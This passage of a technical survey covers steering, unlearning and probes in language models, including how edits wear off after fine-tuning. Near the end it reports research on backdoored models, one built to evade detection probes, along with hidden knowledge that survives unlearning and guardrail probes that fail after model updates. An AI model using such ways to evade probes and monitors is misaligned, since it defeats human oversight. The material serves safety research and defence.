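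The method also makes safety depend on the later steering. Anyone who obtains the weights and leaves out the steering gets a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text. This may be acceptable if the developer serves the model from its own computers, but filtering a dangerous subject out of the training data looks safer if the weights are published, because users then have no edit to switch off.

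Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the role of entanglement more directly. They again used selective gradient masking on Wikipedia, but kept the reserved part after training and varied how much of the run used masking, from none to all. The six resulting 254-million-parameter models differed in how separate biology was from everything else. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model.

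For the same loss of biology knowledge, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one under two of the three methods, including RMU. Under the third method, the improvement was a factor of 1.3, with overlapping margins of error. The data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models, although masking may have changed other things in them besides entanglement. For a developer, this means that pre-training can determine how much damage a later edit does, and that the damage an edit does to one base model may not predict the damage to another.

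Developers can also apply a pre-training technique to an existing model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The method trains only the experts and routers, and freezes everything that all tokens share. It uses hazardous text to update a set of target experts, and general text to update the original experts while the target experts are switched off. Because the original experts are no longer trained on hazardous text, their existing hazardous knowledge decays, and the developer can then remove the target experts. The method uses gradient routing much as Shilov and colleagues did, but doesn't require training a model from scratch.

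### Building the concepts into the network

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, goes further and trains a model with named concepts from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, one block at a time. The team trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens and then, in mid-training, on another 150 billion with extra code and mathematics.

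Before training, the researchers built a list of more than 33,000 concepts from the topics and styles of millions of documents, and trained an annotator to mark which concepts appear in each passage of the corpus. Because the labels come from the text, they stay fixed and don't go out of date as the network changes.

The concepts sit between the last ordinary layer and the step that scores the next token. There, the score of a token y is an exact sum:

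score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y.

Each kᵢ is the activity of a labelled concept and Kᵢ is its direction. The u and U terms are the activities and directions of unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, ε is a remainder, and W_y is the vector for the token. In an invented example, the word "brilliant" has a score of 2.8, with 1.5 from a concept for praise, 0.8 from one for poetry, 0.4 from unnamed concepts and 0.1 from the remainder. Removing the praise term lowers the score to 1.3.

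Training rewarded the model for detecting the labelled concepts as well as for predicting text. The model detected the concepts badly at first, so the team fed in the correct labels and gradually replaced them with the model's own guesses.

An operator steers the model by adding Kᵢ, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength, to the activations from a chosen layer onwards. This requires no contrasting pairs, because the model already uses this direction to make predictions. But the exact sum does not fully predict the result, because the added vector also changes what later layers compute.

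To suppress a concept for academic publishing, the team first subtracted it from the scores of all words, but this made words that pointed away from it, such as "problem" and "breakpoints", more likely. They now subtract it only from the scores of words that point towards it.

A concept's name can still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The sum would correctly show how much the concept contributed, but a developer who suppressed "sports" would also suppress that information about gender.

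Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the benchmark average of open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the gap reflects both the concepts and Steerling-8B's shorter training run. The team's smaller models, trained with and without concepts across a thousandfold range of compute, give a better measure of the concepts' effect. In these models, the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

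The overhead is low partly because only the final step has labels, and the layers before it are as hard to interpret as those in any other model. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, instead put a sparse layer before every MLP block. At 1.3 billion parameters, they estimate that their models take 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as ordinary models of similar ability. Their sparse layers' features matched or outperformed those of an SAE fitted to an ordinary model after training, including in steering. As with an SAE, somebody must label the features after training.

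Guide Labs' best-known safety figure comes from *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), which appeared five months before the company's technical paper. *Alignment Without Retraining* reports that changing Steerling-8B's concepts during text generation cut the share of prompts that drew a harmful response from 80% to 29%. The prompts concerned weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation, and the model had not been fine-tuned. The operator suppressed the concepts behind harmful replies, or copied in the concept pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that".

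Copying in a refusal would presumably make the model refuse harmless requests too, such as one for a cake recipe, so the operator first has to know which prompts are harmful. The post gives no refusal rate for harmless prompts. It compares the result with fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, which reduced harmful responses less. But the fine-tuned model was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so the difference could be due to the model rather than the method. Guide Labs also didn't steer an ordinary model with vectors extracted after training, which would have shown what the built-in concepts add.

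Madsen and colleagues argue that such constraints work best while representations are forming, because fine-tuning can only restructure existing ones. Even so, the fall from 80% to 29% came from editing a finished model, using representations formed in pre-training. In the toxic-text experiment, too, pre-training formed the representations and a later edit used them.

### The stages side by side

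The costs in the table come from models of very different sizes, and the two mid-training figures are based on the assumption that cost is proportional to the number of tokens. None of the studies in the last column compares a pre-training edit with preventative steering, or with a reward read from a probe, on the same behaviour.

| Stage | What a developer can change | Cost of one trial | Precision | Studies that tested two stages on the same behaviour |
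|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Text, gradient routes, architecture | Under 200 H100-hours (1 billion parameters); about 20,000 (6.9 billion); over a million GPU-hours (Olmo 3, 32 billion) | Whole subjects, with slight damage to neighbouring ones | O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford and Shilov and colleagues, each against removal after training |
| Mid-training, or a short round after it | Selected text, added documents | About 1,800 H100-hours, or 36 for the short round (6.9 billion) | A described way of behaving, measured on two-choice questions | Tice and colleagues, against the same kind of text throughout pre-training |
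| Post-training | Examples, rewards, activations and gradients during training | 661 GPU-hours for preference training (Olmo 3, 32 billion) | A named trait; reliable for planted traits, uneven for natural ones | Li and colleagues, preference training after clean or toxic text; Wybitul and colleagues, unlearning after more or less masking |
| Finished model | Weights, or activations while it writes | Minutes on one GPU for a small weight edit (0.8 billion) | One direction, with off-target effects that depend on the base model | Li and colleagues, steering after clean or toxic text |

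## Whether post-training edits last

Models keep changing after an edit. Developers add rounds of training, companies fine-tune a model on their own documents, and operators compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Suppose a developer writes the flattery vector into a model's weights with a negative strength, and a customer then fine-tunes the edited model on old support transcripts. The model may start to flatter again. Even if it doesn't, fine-tuning may have moved the activations, so that the developer's old probe and steering vector no longer match flattery. An edit intended to remove knowledge may also leave it in the weights, and later training or a differently worded question may bring it out.

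### Five edited models after ordinary fine-tuning

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether a steered model's original behaviour returns after fine-tuning. They wrote two steering edits into separate copies of each of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit reduced refusals of harmful requests, and the other made answers shorter.

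Glass and colleagues then trained all the parameters of the edited models. Some copies went through supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Others went through about 420 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model fitted to human preferences scores the model's replies. Both kinds of training worked against the refusal edit, although they did not choose the data to undo the edits. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples, some 260, contain refusals, and the reward model gives harmful replies low scores. Little in either dataset favours long answers.

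The refusal edit lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. The rate was back at 61% after supervised fine-tuning but only 7% after RLHF. The brevity edit cut answers from 108 tokens to 61, and they averaged 69 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after RLHF. To compare models, the researchers calculated how much of each edit's effect remained:

(original − after training) / (original − edited).

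Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 1% after the edit and then rose to 51% with further training, so 45/95, or 47%, of the edit's effect remained. A figure above 100% means training strengthened the effect, and a negative figure means the behaviour went past its original level.

| Model | Refusal edit, supervised | Refusal edit, RLHF | Brevity edit, supervised | Brevity edit, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
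| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 100% | 118% | 109% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 101% | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15% | 98% | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −4% | 89% | −3% | 96% |
| Mean | 31% | 98% | 73% | 103% |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF. The average for brevity combines different results across models. The three Llama models stayed as brief as the edit had made them, or became briefer, while SOLAR returned to its old length. Qwen's 29% looks worse than it is, because its answers started at only 31 tokens and grew by about ten.

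SOLAR's −4% understates how much of the edit survived. Its refusal rate was 60% originally and 62% after the edit and fine-tuning, but an unedited SOLAR given the same fine-tuning rose to 79%. The edited model's rate was therefore 17 points lower than that of the unedited model with the same training. Developers who want to know what is left of an edit should compare the edited model with an unedited one given the same later training, as well as with the original.

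Glass and colleagues point out that the gap between 69% and 2% does not fairly compare the two training methods. The data differed, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times as high in supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also has a more general advantage here, because demonstrations teach a model to refuse even if it never refuses on its own, while reinforcement learning has few refusals to reward in a model that refuses 1% of the time. A longer reinforcement learning run with more harmful prompts might undo much more of the edit.

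### How a behaviour returns while the edit stays in place

Fine-tuning left the weight edits almost entirely in place, even when the behaviour came back. The researchers measured how strongly each edited matrix still wrote along the steering direction. If an edit had lowered this from 10 to 2 and training raised it to 6, training would have undone half the edit. On average, training undid 0.4% of the edit, and it never undid as much as 2%. The amount it undid did not correlate significantly with how much of the behaviour came back.

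Training changed the weights along the steering direction 2.9 times as much as along a random one. But this change was almost unrelated to what the edit had removed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07 in the models where the researchers could compare the two directly. The matrices were learning to write along the direction in response to different inputs.

A toy model shows why gradient descent can leave an edit nearly untouched even though nothing protects it. Let the amount of praise be

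p = a + 0.5(b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₀₀),

where a is the main route to praise and each b is a weaker one. At first a = 2 and every b is zero, so p = 2. The edit sets a to zero. Then a customer's data call for p = 2 again. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on p, so each b rises half as fast as a. But there are a hundred of them. Training ends with a = 0.077 and every b at 0.038, which brings p back to 2, and the weaker routes supply 96% of it. A developer who inspected a would find the edit 96% intact in a model that flatters as much as before.

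Nothing is blocked here, unlike in the pirate example. The number of other routes is enough by itself, and a language model has far more of them.

This account fits the measurements, but Glass and colleagues did not trace which routes their models used. They measured only the kinds of matrix they had edited, so much of the recovery may have happened elsewhere in the model. They suspect that steering along the old direction again would no longer reverse the behaviour, but they did not test this. They also did not compare the edits with the same behaviours taught by ordinary fine-tuning, which might wear off just as quickly.

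### Knowledge that a test fails to find

Refusals may have come back easily because editing left the models' ability to refuse intact. Facts can return for the same reason. Shone and Dunlap's unlearning study looked for this in public models that others had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The counts below come from 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

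In the usual test, the model answers a four-option question by giving a letter. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The other test leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the texts of the four answers. On this test, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

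The two results are compatible because training can disrupt how a model chooses an answer letter without changing whatever makes the right answer more probable. Shone and Dunlap describe the mechanism in the methods that generalise best as similar to a backdoor, with cybersecurity text as the trigger that disrupts the model's computation. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again. This requires the original model, so it is more a diagnostic test than an attack, but the result would be hard to explain if training had removed the knowledge.

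The probability test is limited because a model may favour an answer for its wording, and because picking the right text out of four is much easier than carrying out an attack. Wording alone probably doesn't explain the results, though, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance on a similar test. The study also covers only one benchmark, and nine of the 23 models did not show the pattern as clearly.

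Older evidence comes from models' outputs. In 2024, as 新智元 recounts, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. The new training could hardly have supplied the answers, so they must still have been in the weights. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a similar gap between apparent and actual forgetting when researchers only changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

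For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the answer. Training that only has to lower a test score can stop long before the model loses the answer.

### Old probes and vectors on a new model

A direction can also become outdated while the behaviour stays the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two instruction-tuned models, froze the probes, and applied them to updated versions of those models. The updates were quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. With four monitoring tasks, six layers and several repeats, this made 2,520 combinations.

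Duan counted how often a probe's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks positive examples above negative ones, dropped by at least 0.05. Quantisation caused such a drop in 1% to 3% of cases and fine-tuning in 43% to 54%. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven fell below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. Probes for personal information had large drops most often, in 57% of all cases. Probes for refusal had them least often, in 8%, even though one of the fine-tuning runs trained refusal, so the subject of the training is a poor guide to which probes will fail.

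The updated models still contained most of the information, and probes refitted to them recovered most of the lost performance. Another repair method, which needs no labels, also recovered most of it. This method runs both versions of the model on the same texts and learns a mapping between their activations. In a smaller test, it repaired all 111 cases that needed repair.

A probe can still rank answers correctly after fine-tuning and yet become useless in practice. In the invented example, the flattery probe wrongly flags one of the three candid answers. If fine-tuning shifts the activations so that every score rises by 4, every flattering answer still scores higher than every candid one, but the probe wrongly flags two of the three candid answers.

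Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same thing in public models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every case, and all 18 would have met Duan's criteria. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases, and in one it fell by half or more, which makes a monitor too lenient. Resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts corrected the rate in all nine first-phase cases and required no new labels.

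A shifted threshold matters when a probe is used to flag rollouts or drop training examples. It matters less when the probe's score is part of a GRPO reward, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels any constant added to every score.

Much of the movement seems to happen early in post-training. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that reused probes across the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and a Qwen model. Most of the gap between old and refitted probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. In another study, updating an already post-trained model shifted the threshold less than updating a base model did.

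Steering vectors transfer only partly between related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve reasoning and tested them on related models. Vectors from an instruction-tuned or mathematics version gave a base model between 28% and 74% of the gain from its own vectors. Other directions transfer well. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) averaged the difference in activations between a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and its base version. Adding this average to the base model raised the rate at which it followed cues in the prompt from 18% to almost 90%, while a random direction of about the same length changed nothing. So the base model could already respond to the direction that fine-tuning made prominent.

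SAEs also often still work after a model changes. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), SAEs fitted to the base version of Dream-7B, which generates text by diffusion, worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs fitted to that version, except at the deepest layer. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied an existing SAE to Gemma 3 1B after deleting half of the model's weights. The share of variation that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose from 1.1% to 2.4% when the researchers chose carefully which weights to delete, and to 7.7% when they deleted the smallest ones. SAEs transfer less well between stages of pre-training. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE fitted to the final output weights of a small Pythia model failed on early checkpoints. Even when an SAE still reconstructs well, a feature may no longer have the same effect, as the backtracking direction showed.

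Directions change most when a model is trained against them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower a probe's score for harmful replies. With a frozen probe, the activations for harmful text crossed to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. When the researchers kept updating the probe, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, but a simple probe could still detect the concept. Goodfire's frozen copy avoids this problem for the reward, but a monitor on the trained model itself needs refitting.

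### Where to put an edit and when to test it again

These results favour making a weight edit after the last planned training run, with a vector computed from the model that users will get. A developer who computes the flattery vector before supervised fine-tuning should expect the largest shift right after it. Recomputing the vector takes only the original pairs of texts and a forward pass for each. If the developer also runs the model, steering during generation is safer than a weight edit because the developer can replace the vector after each update.

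Edits that act during training, such as preventative steering, have to be applied in the run whose data would produce the trait, and a later run may still produce it. If a developer protects a model from flattery during supervised fine-tuning and then trains it on preference pairs that reward praise, the developer needs to check the preference data separately.

Publishers of open weights don't control how others fine-tune them, but they can tell users which behaviours depend on an edit and supply the tests. Users can also search a new dataset for examples that oppose the edit. In OpenOrca, that would have meant finding about 260 refusals among 262,144 examples, though nobody has shown how much of the edit would survive if they were removed.

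Any fine-tuning, even a small LoRA run, is a reason to repeat the behavioural tests, reset the probes' thresholds and check that the vector still steers. Quantisation is less likely to disrupt probes, but Glass and colleagues cite work in which it restored unlearned knowledge, so the knowledge tests should be repeated on a quantised model. Those tests should include answer probabilities and some fine-tuning on related facts, because a model can score low on multiple-choice questions and still hold the knowledge. If the weights will be published, filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training text, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is more durable than removing it in post-training.

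## Benchmarks, side effects and tests that mislead

Suppose a developer subtracts the flattery vector and the model's score on a sycophancy test falls by half. The model may have become more candid, but the score would fall in the same way if the model had started to disagree with everyone, or to write so badly that a judge found no praise in its replies.

### What a targeted edit has to show

A targeted edit changes one behaviour and leaves the rest alone. Showing this takes several measurements:

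| Measurement | For the flattery edit | What a developer could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | How often written replies flatter the user | The edit does nothing |
| Fluency | Whether the replies read like normal text | Garbled replies count as candid |
| Retained abilities | Mathematics, programming and knowledge | The model becomes candid but less competent |
| Off-target effects | Agreement with true statements, refusals of harmful requests | The model contradicts users who are right |
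| Unfamiliar prompts | New topics, other languages, long conversations | The edit works only on texts like those behind the vector |

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 critique, reports that steering tended to reduce models' abilities, often by a lot, and that many studies either didn't measure the damage or underestimated it. It recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts good existing text.

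Off-target effects are harder to measure because the developer has to guess which behaviours to test. For example, persona steering barely affected scores on a general-knowledge test but changed refusals a great deal.

The developer also needs to compare the edit with the instruction "be candid" and with fine-tuning on candid replies. If the instruction works as well as the vector, the vector may not be worth the trouble. A third comparison uses a random vector of the same size, to check that the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

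"Equal size" is less simple than it sounds. If a developer adds a vector of length α to an activation h, and θ is the angle between them, the new length is given by

‖h'‖² = ‖h‖² + α² + 2α‖h‖ cos θ.

Suppose an activation h and the vector added to it both have length 10 (‖h‖ = α = 10). If the vector points the same way as h, the activation doubles in length to 20 and doesn't turn. If the vector is perpendicular to h, the activation grows only to 14.1 but turns by 45 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to nearly every activation, and a steering vector may not be. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* argues that steering methods differ mainly in how they combine turning the activation with changing its length. A fair random control should match the steering vector in both the turn and the change in length.

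### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods for steering a model or detecting a concept in it. The results reflect the state of the field in January 2025, when the benchmark was published. The researchers tested two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of existing SAE features. Methods that needed training data got 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

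The steered model then answered ten general instructions for each concept. A judge model gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: how well it incorporated the concept (c), how well it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any of them is 0.

| Reply | c | i | f | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
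|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer that mentions the bridge naturally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Mentions the bridge but half ignores the instruction | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Good answer with no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Nothing but "bridge bridge bridge" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

A method therefore gets no credit if it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged or breaks the model. The researchers chose the strength of the edit on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five, so that a method couldn't benefit from a strength that happened to suit the instructions it was scored on.

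Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, a new method that jointly learns to detect a concept and steer towards it, was the only method acting on activations that was competitive with them. SAE features did worse than a simple difference of means at both steering and detecting concepts, and the difference of means was among the best detectors.

The benchmark favours prompting in one respect, because asking a model to mention a bridge is easy. It also scores methods only on adding a concept. Its ranking might not apply when a developer wants to remove flattery, or to change a model that ignores instructions telling it to behave well.

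### The reply on behalf of SAE features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) argued that the benchmark had understated the value of SAEs. They used the 9-billion-parameter model and the same kind of scoring, but changed almost everything about how they chose and used the features.

| | AxBench | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Descriptions written by a language model | Tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts |
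| Features tested | 500 sampled for each layer | The best 50 matches between a feature and a tag |
| Steering strength | One value for all features | The best of 20 values for each feature |
| Instructions per feature | 10 | 20, reused in repeated splits |
| How the feature acts | Its direction is added | Its activity is fixed at a set value |

Features were matched with tags by treating each feature as a simple classifier. If a feature was active on more than a certain share of a post's words, it predicted the tag, say "baseball". These predictions were compared with the tags users had chosen. Rare tags were dropped, and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output were screened out.

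With these features, the overall score in several forums was about level with the figure Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA fine-tuning, but still below the score for prompting. On the concept score alone, the features closed most of the gap with prompting, which suggests that the labels described their effects well.

Part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen found that prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels. They didn't repeat the LoRA test on the tags, so the comparison is between SAE steering on one list of concepts and fine-tuning on another.

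Selection explains another part, since the selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones even under their old labels. Selecting features this way is useful for finding out whether SAEs contain any that steer well. But a developer who needs to reduce flattery can't switch to a concept that is easier to steer, and the study doesn't show how likely a given concept is to have a good feature.

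Removing the screen for influence on the output lowered the scores only modestly. Denser SAEs, in which more features are active at once, worked about as well as sparse ones.

Jørgensen and Hansen are cautious about using feature steering in products. They call it "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking that a feature's label is right. Shone and Dunlap found that a simpler method, steering with the output vectors of ordinary neurons, works about as well as trained methods and needs no extra training.

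### Averages that hide reversals

An average improvement can hide prompts where the edit makes the behaviour worse. Suppose steering makes a candid reply 20 percentage points more likely on 70 of 100 prompts, and 15 points less likely on the other 30. The average is a gain of 9.5 points, even though the model is more flattering on nearly a third of the prompts. Braun describes this as a central problem with steering vectors. In the earlier work he reviews, the effect often varied from prompt to prompt, some behaviours didn't respond to steering at all, and vectors could fail when the wording of the prompt changed.

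*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) points out that developers will need vectors for behaviours that models do not normally produce. Tests on prompts where the model was already fairly candid may give little evidence of how well a vector works on the prompts where the model flatters most.

Rewriting the training prompts doesn't seem to make steering more reliable. Braun computed vectors from seven types of prompt for the same behaviours. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well on average, and they tended to struggle with the same behaviours. This suggests that the difficulty comes from how the model represents those behaviours. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) concludes that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the target behaviour.

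How well steering works depends on the model as much as on the prompt. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers had previously tested these methods on only a handful of models. Many models did not improve, and some got worse.

One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the model's next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability grew between the two. Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on a test of common misconceptions, using the best settings they could find for each of ten models. Accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. The largest gain, from 26% to 32%, was in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, which belongs to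 the model family DoLa's inventors had used. In the largest Qwen 2 model, accuracy fell from 44% to 39%.

DoLa assumes that facts emerge gradually across the layers. Researchers examined the layers of four of the models and found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so comparing with earlier layers could help little. They also found a mistake in the original scoring, and correcting it cut Llama's gain on one measure from 23 points to 11.

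Training a vector on very little data makes reliability worse. Researchers can optimise a vector by gradient descent on a single example, which helps when a bad behaviour is too rare for anyone to have hundreds of pairs. In one experiment, researchers trained 24 such vectors to stop Gemma 2 2B from refusing harmful requests. Most of the vectors differed only in the prompt and the training objective. The best one worked on 96.9% of new requests, but only three of the 24 worked on more than 70%. A developer who tried one prompt and got a good vector would overestimate the method's reliability.

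Such vectors can also affect behaviour beyond their training example. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports that they can cause the same kind of broad misbehaviour as fine-tuning on insecure code. The post presents this as a reason for hope, because if one direction controls many kinds of misbehaviour, a developer could target that direction instead of addressing each kind separately. This approach depends on the direction having a stable meaning.

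### Labels that fail at another strength

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested how stable a feature's meaning is by varying the steering strength and by steering with several features together. Researchers normally label a feature from the texts that activate it most, then confirm the label by steering with that feature at one typical strength.

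One feature of Qwen3-1.7B was most active when the model gave disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. When it was steered towards the feature at a strength of 500, it began to write like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimers were gone, although anyone relying on the feature's label would have expected more of them.

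A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. With the feature suppressed at a strength of 200, the model dropped the disclaimer and spoke as "we", and its text passed every coherence check.

These strengths are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the activations. At the steered layers, the average activation had a length of about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in a Llama model, so adding a vector of length 100 would be a small change in Qwen but a very large one in Llama.

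Side effects can also depend on which edits a developer combines, so testing each edit alone can miss them. In one experiment, researchers suppressed three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup with any one of them suppressed, but with all three suppressed, its recipes and its instructions for changing a tyre were grammatical but full of placeholder words.

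They then checked whether any edit of that size would have done the same. The joint edit and the random directions both made activations about 1.5 times as long and turned them by about 50 degrees. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 replies with the joint edit and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the choice of directions caused the placeholder text. But the random directions also reduced the model's variety of words by about a third.

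The usual software for spotting broken text, which looks for loops and unusual lengths, detected little of this. It reported no breakdown at some settings where word variety had fallen to a third of normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added a measure of word variety and rechecked all their results. They also searched the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for more coherent changes of voice, using criteria fixed in advance, and found none. The settings strong enough to change the voice had already degraded the text, so the search doesn't show whether coherent changes are rare.

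### One vector, four tasks

In November 2026, Hewitt deliberately produced a much more extreme version of the same kind of failure. He made a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths. This directly challenges the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Researchers usually take the hypothesis to include two further claims, that multiplying a direction by a larger number gives more of the same concept and that adding two directions gives both concepts at once. The four-task vector is a counterexample to the first claim. He also made pairs of vectors that contradict the second, because each vector steers for one task but their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

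It may seem odd that adding more of the same vector can change the subject. But the layers after the edit aren't linear, and a few ordinary neurons are enough to produce the effect. Let r(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is what many simple neurons compute. Suppose later layers turn the strength α into two behaviours like this:

A = r(α) − 2r(α − 1) + r(α − 2)

B = r(α − 2) − 2r(α − 3) + r(α − 4)

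| α | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

A developer would name the vector after A if they tested it at a strength of 1 and after B if they tested it at 3, but each name is correct only at the strength tested.

One objection is that Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, whereas a difference of means reflects something the model already does. Hewitt replies that averages of activations in a high-dimensional space are also odd objects, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples.

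That demand seems fair, but the AI-disclaimer feature is better evidence of how ordinary directions behave, because nobody trained it to switch. Its failure was also milder. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, and that probes and steering often work.

One direction can produce several behaviours, and a single behaviour can also have many directions. Braun's seven types of prompt gave different directions for the same behaviour, and vectors trained on different single examples have very low cosine similarity. "The flattery direction" is therefore best read as shorthand for a test result, that adding this vector at this layer and strength reduced flattery on these prompts. Hewitt advises expecting networks to respond to edits in complicated ways and relying on strong evaluations.

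### Sixteen models with backdoors

A direction can also be good for reading a behaviour but useless for changing it. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed the refusal direction from an open model. Individuals upload most of them, and any of them could also contain a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

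One study tested a probe direction built from six questions that researchers at Anthropic had used to detect models with hidden triggers. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user worried about an unknown backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

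A small example shows how an accurate probe can fail in this way. Suppose a backdoor adds s to the first of two numbers in an activation, and the topic of the text adds 10n to the first number and n to the second:

h = (s + 10n, n).

The probe (1, −10) computes (s + 10n) − 10n = s, so it detects the backdoor perfectly whatever the topic is. But its cosine similarity with (1, 0), the direction in which the backdoor writes, is only 0.1. If s = 1, a push of (−0.01, +0.1) lowers the probe's reading to about zero, as if the backdoor were off. The first number, which the rest of the model uses to trigger the bad behaviour, has fallen by only 0.01, so the model behaves as before.

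This may or may not explain the result in the 16 models, but it shows why a developer needs to test the behaviour itself after steering along a probe. An attacker can also make a probe less useful. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models trained to have the same activations on poisoned prompts as clean models, which would leave very little for a probe to detect.

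Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice answer depends on a single token, while a written answer may need hundreds of good tokens. If steering spoils one token in 200, the model still picks the right letter 99.5% of the time, but only 22% of its 300-token answers contain no spoiled token. The real gap will be smaller, because many spoiled tokens are harmless and a model can sometimes recover.

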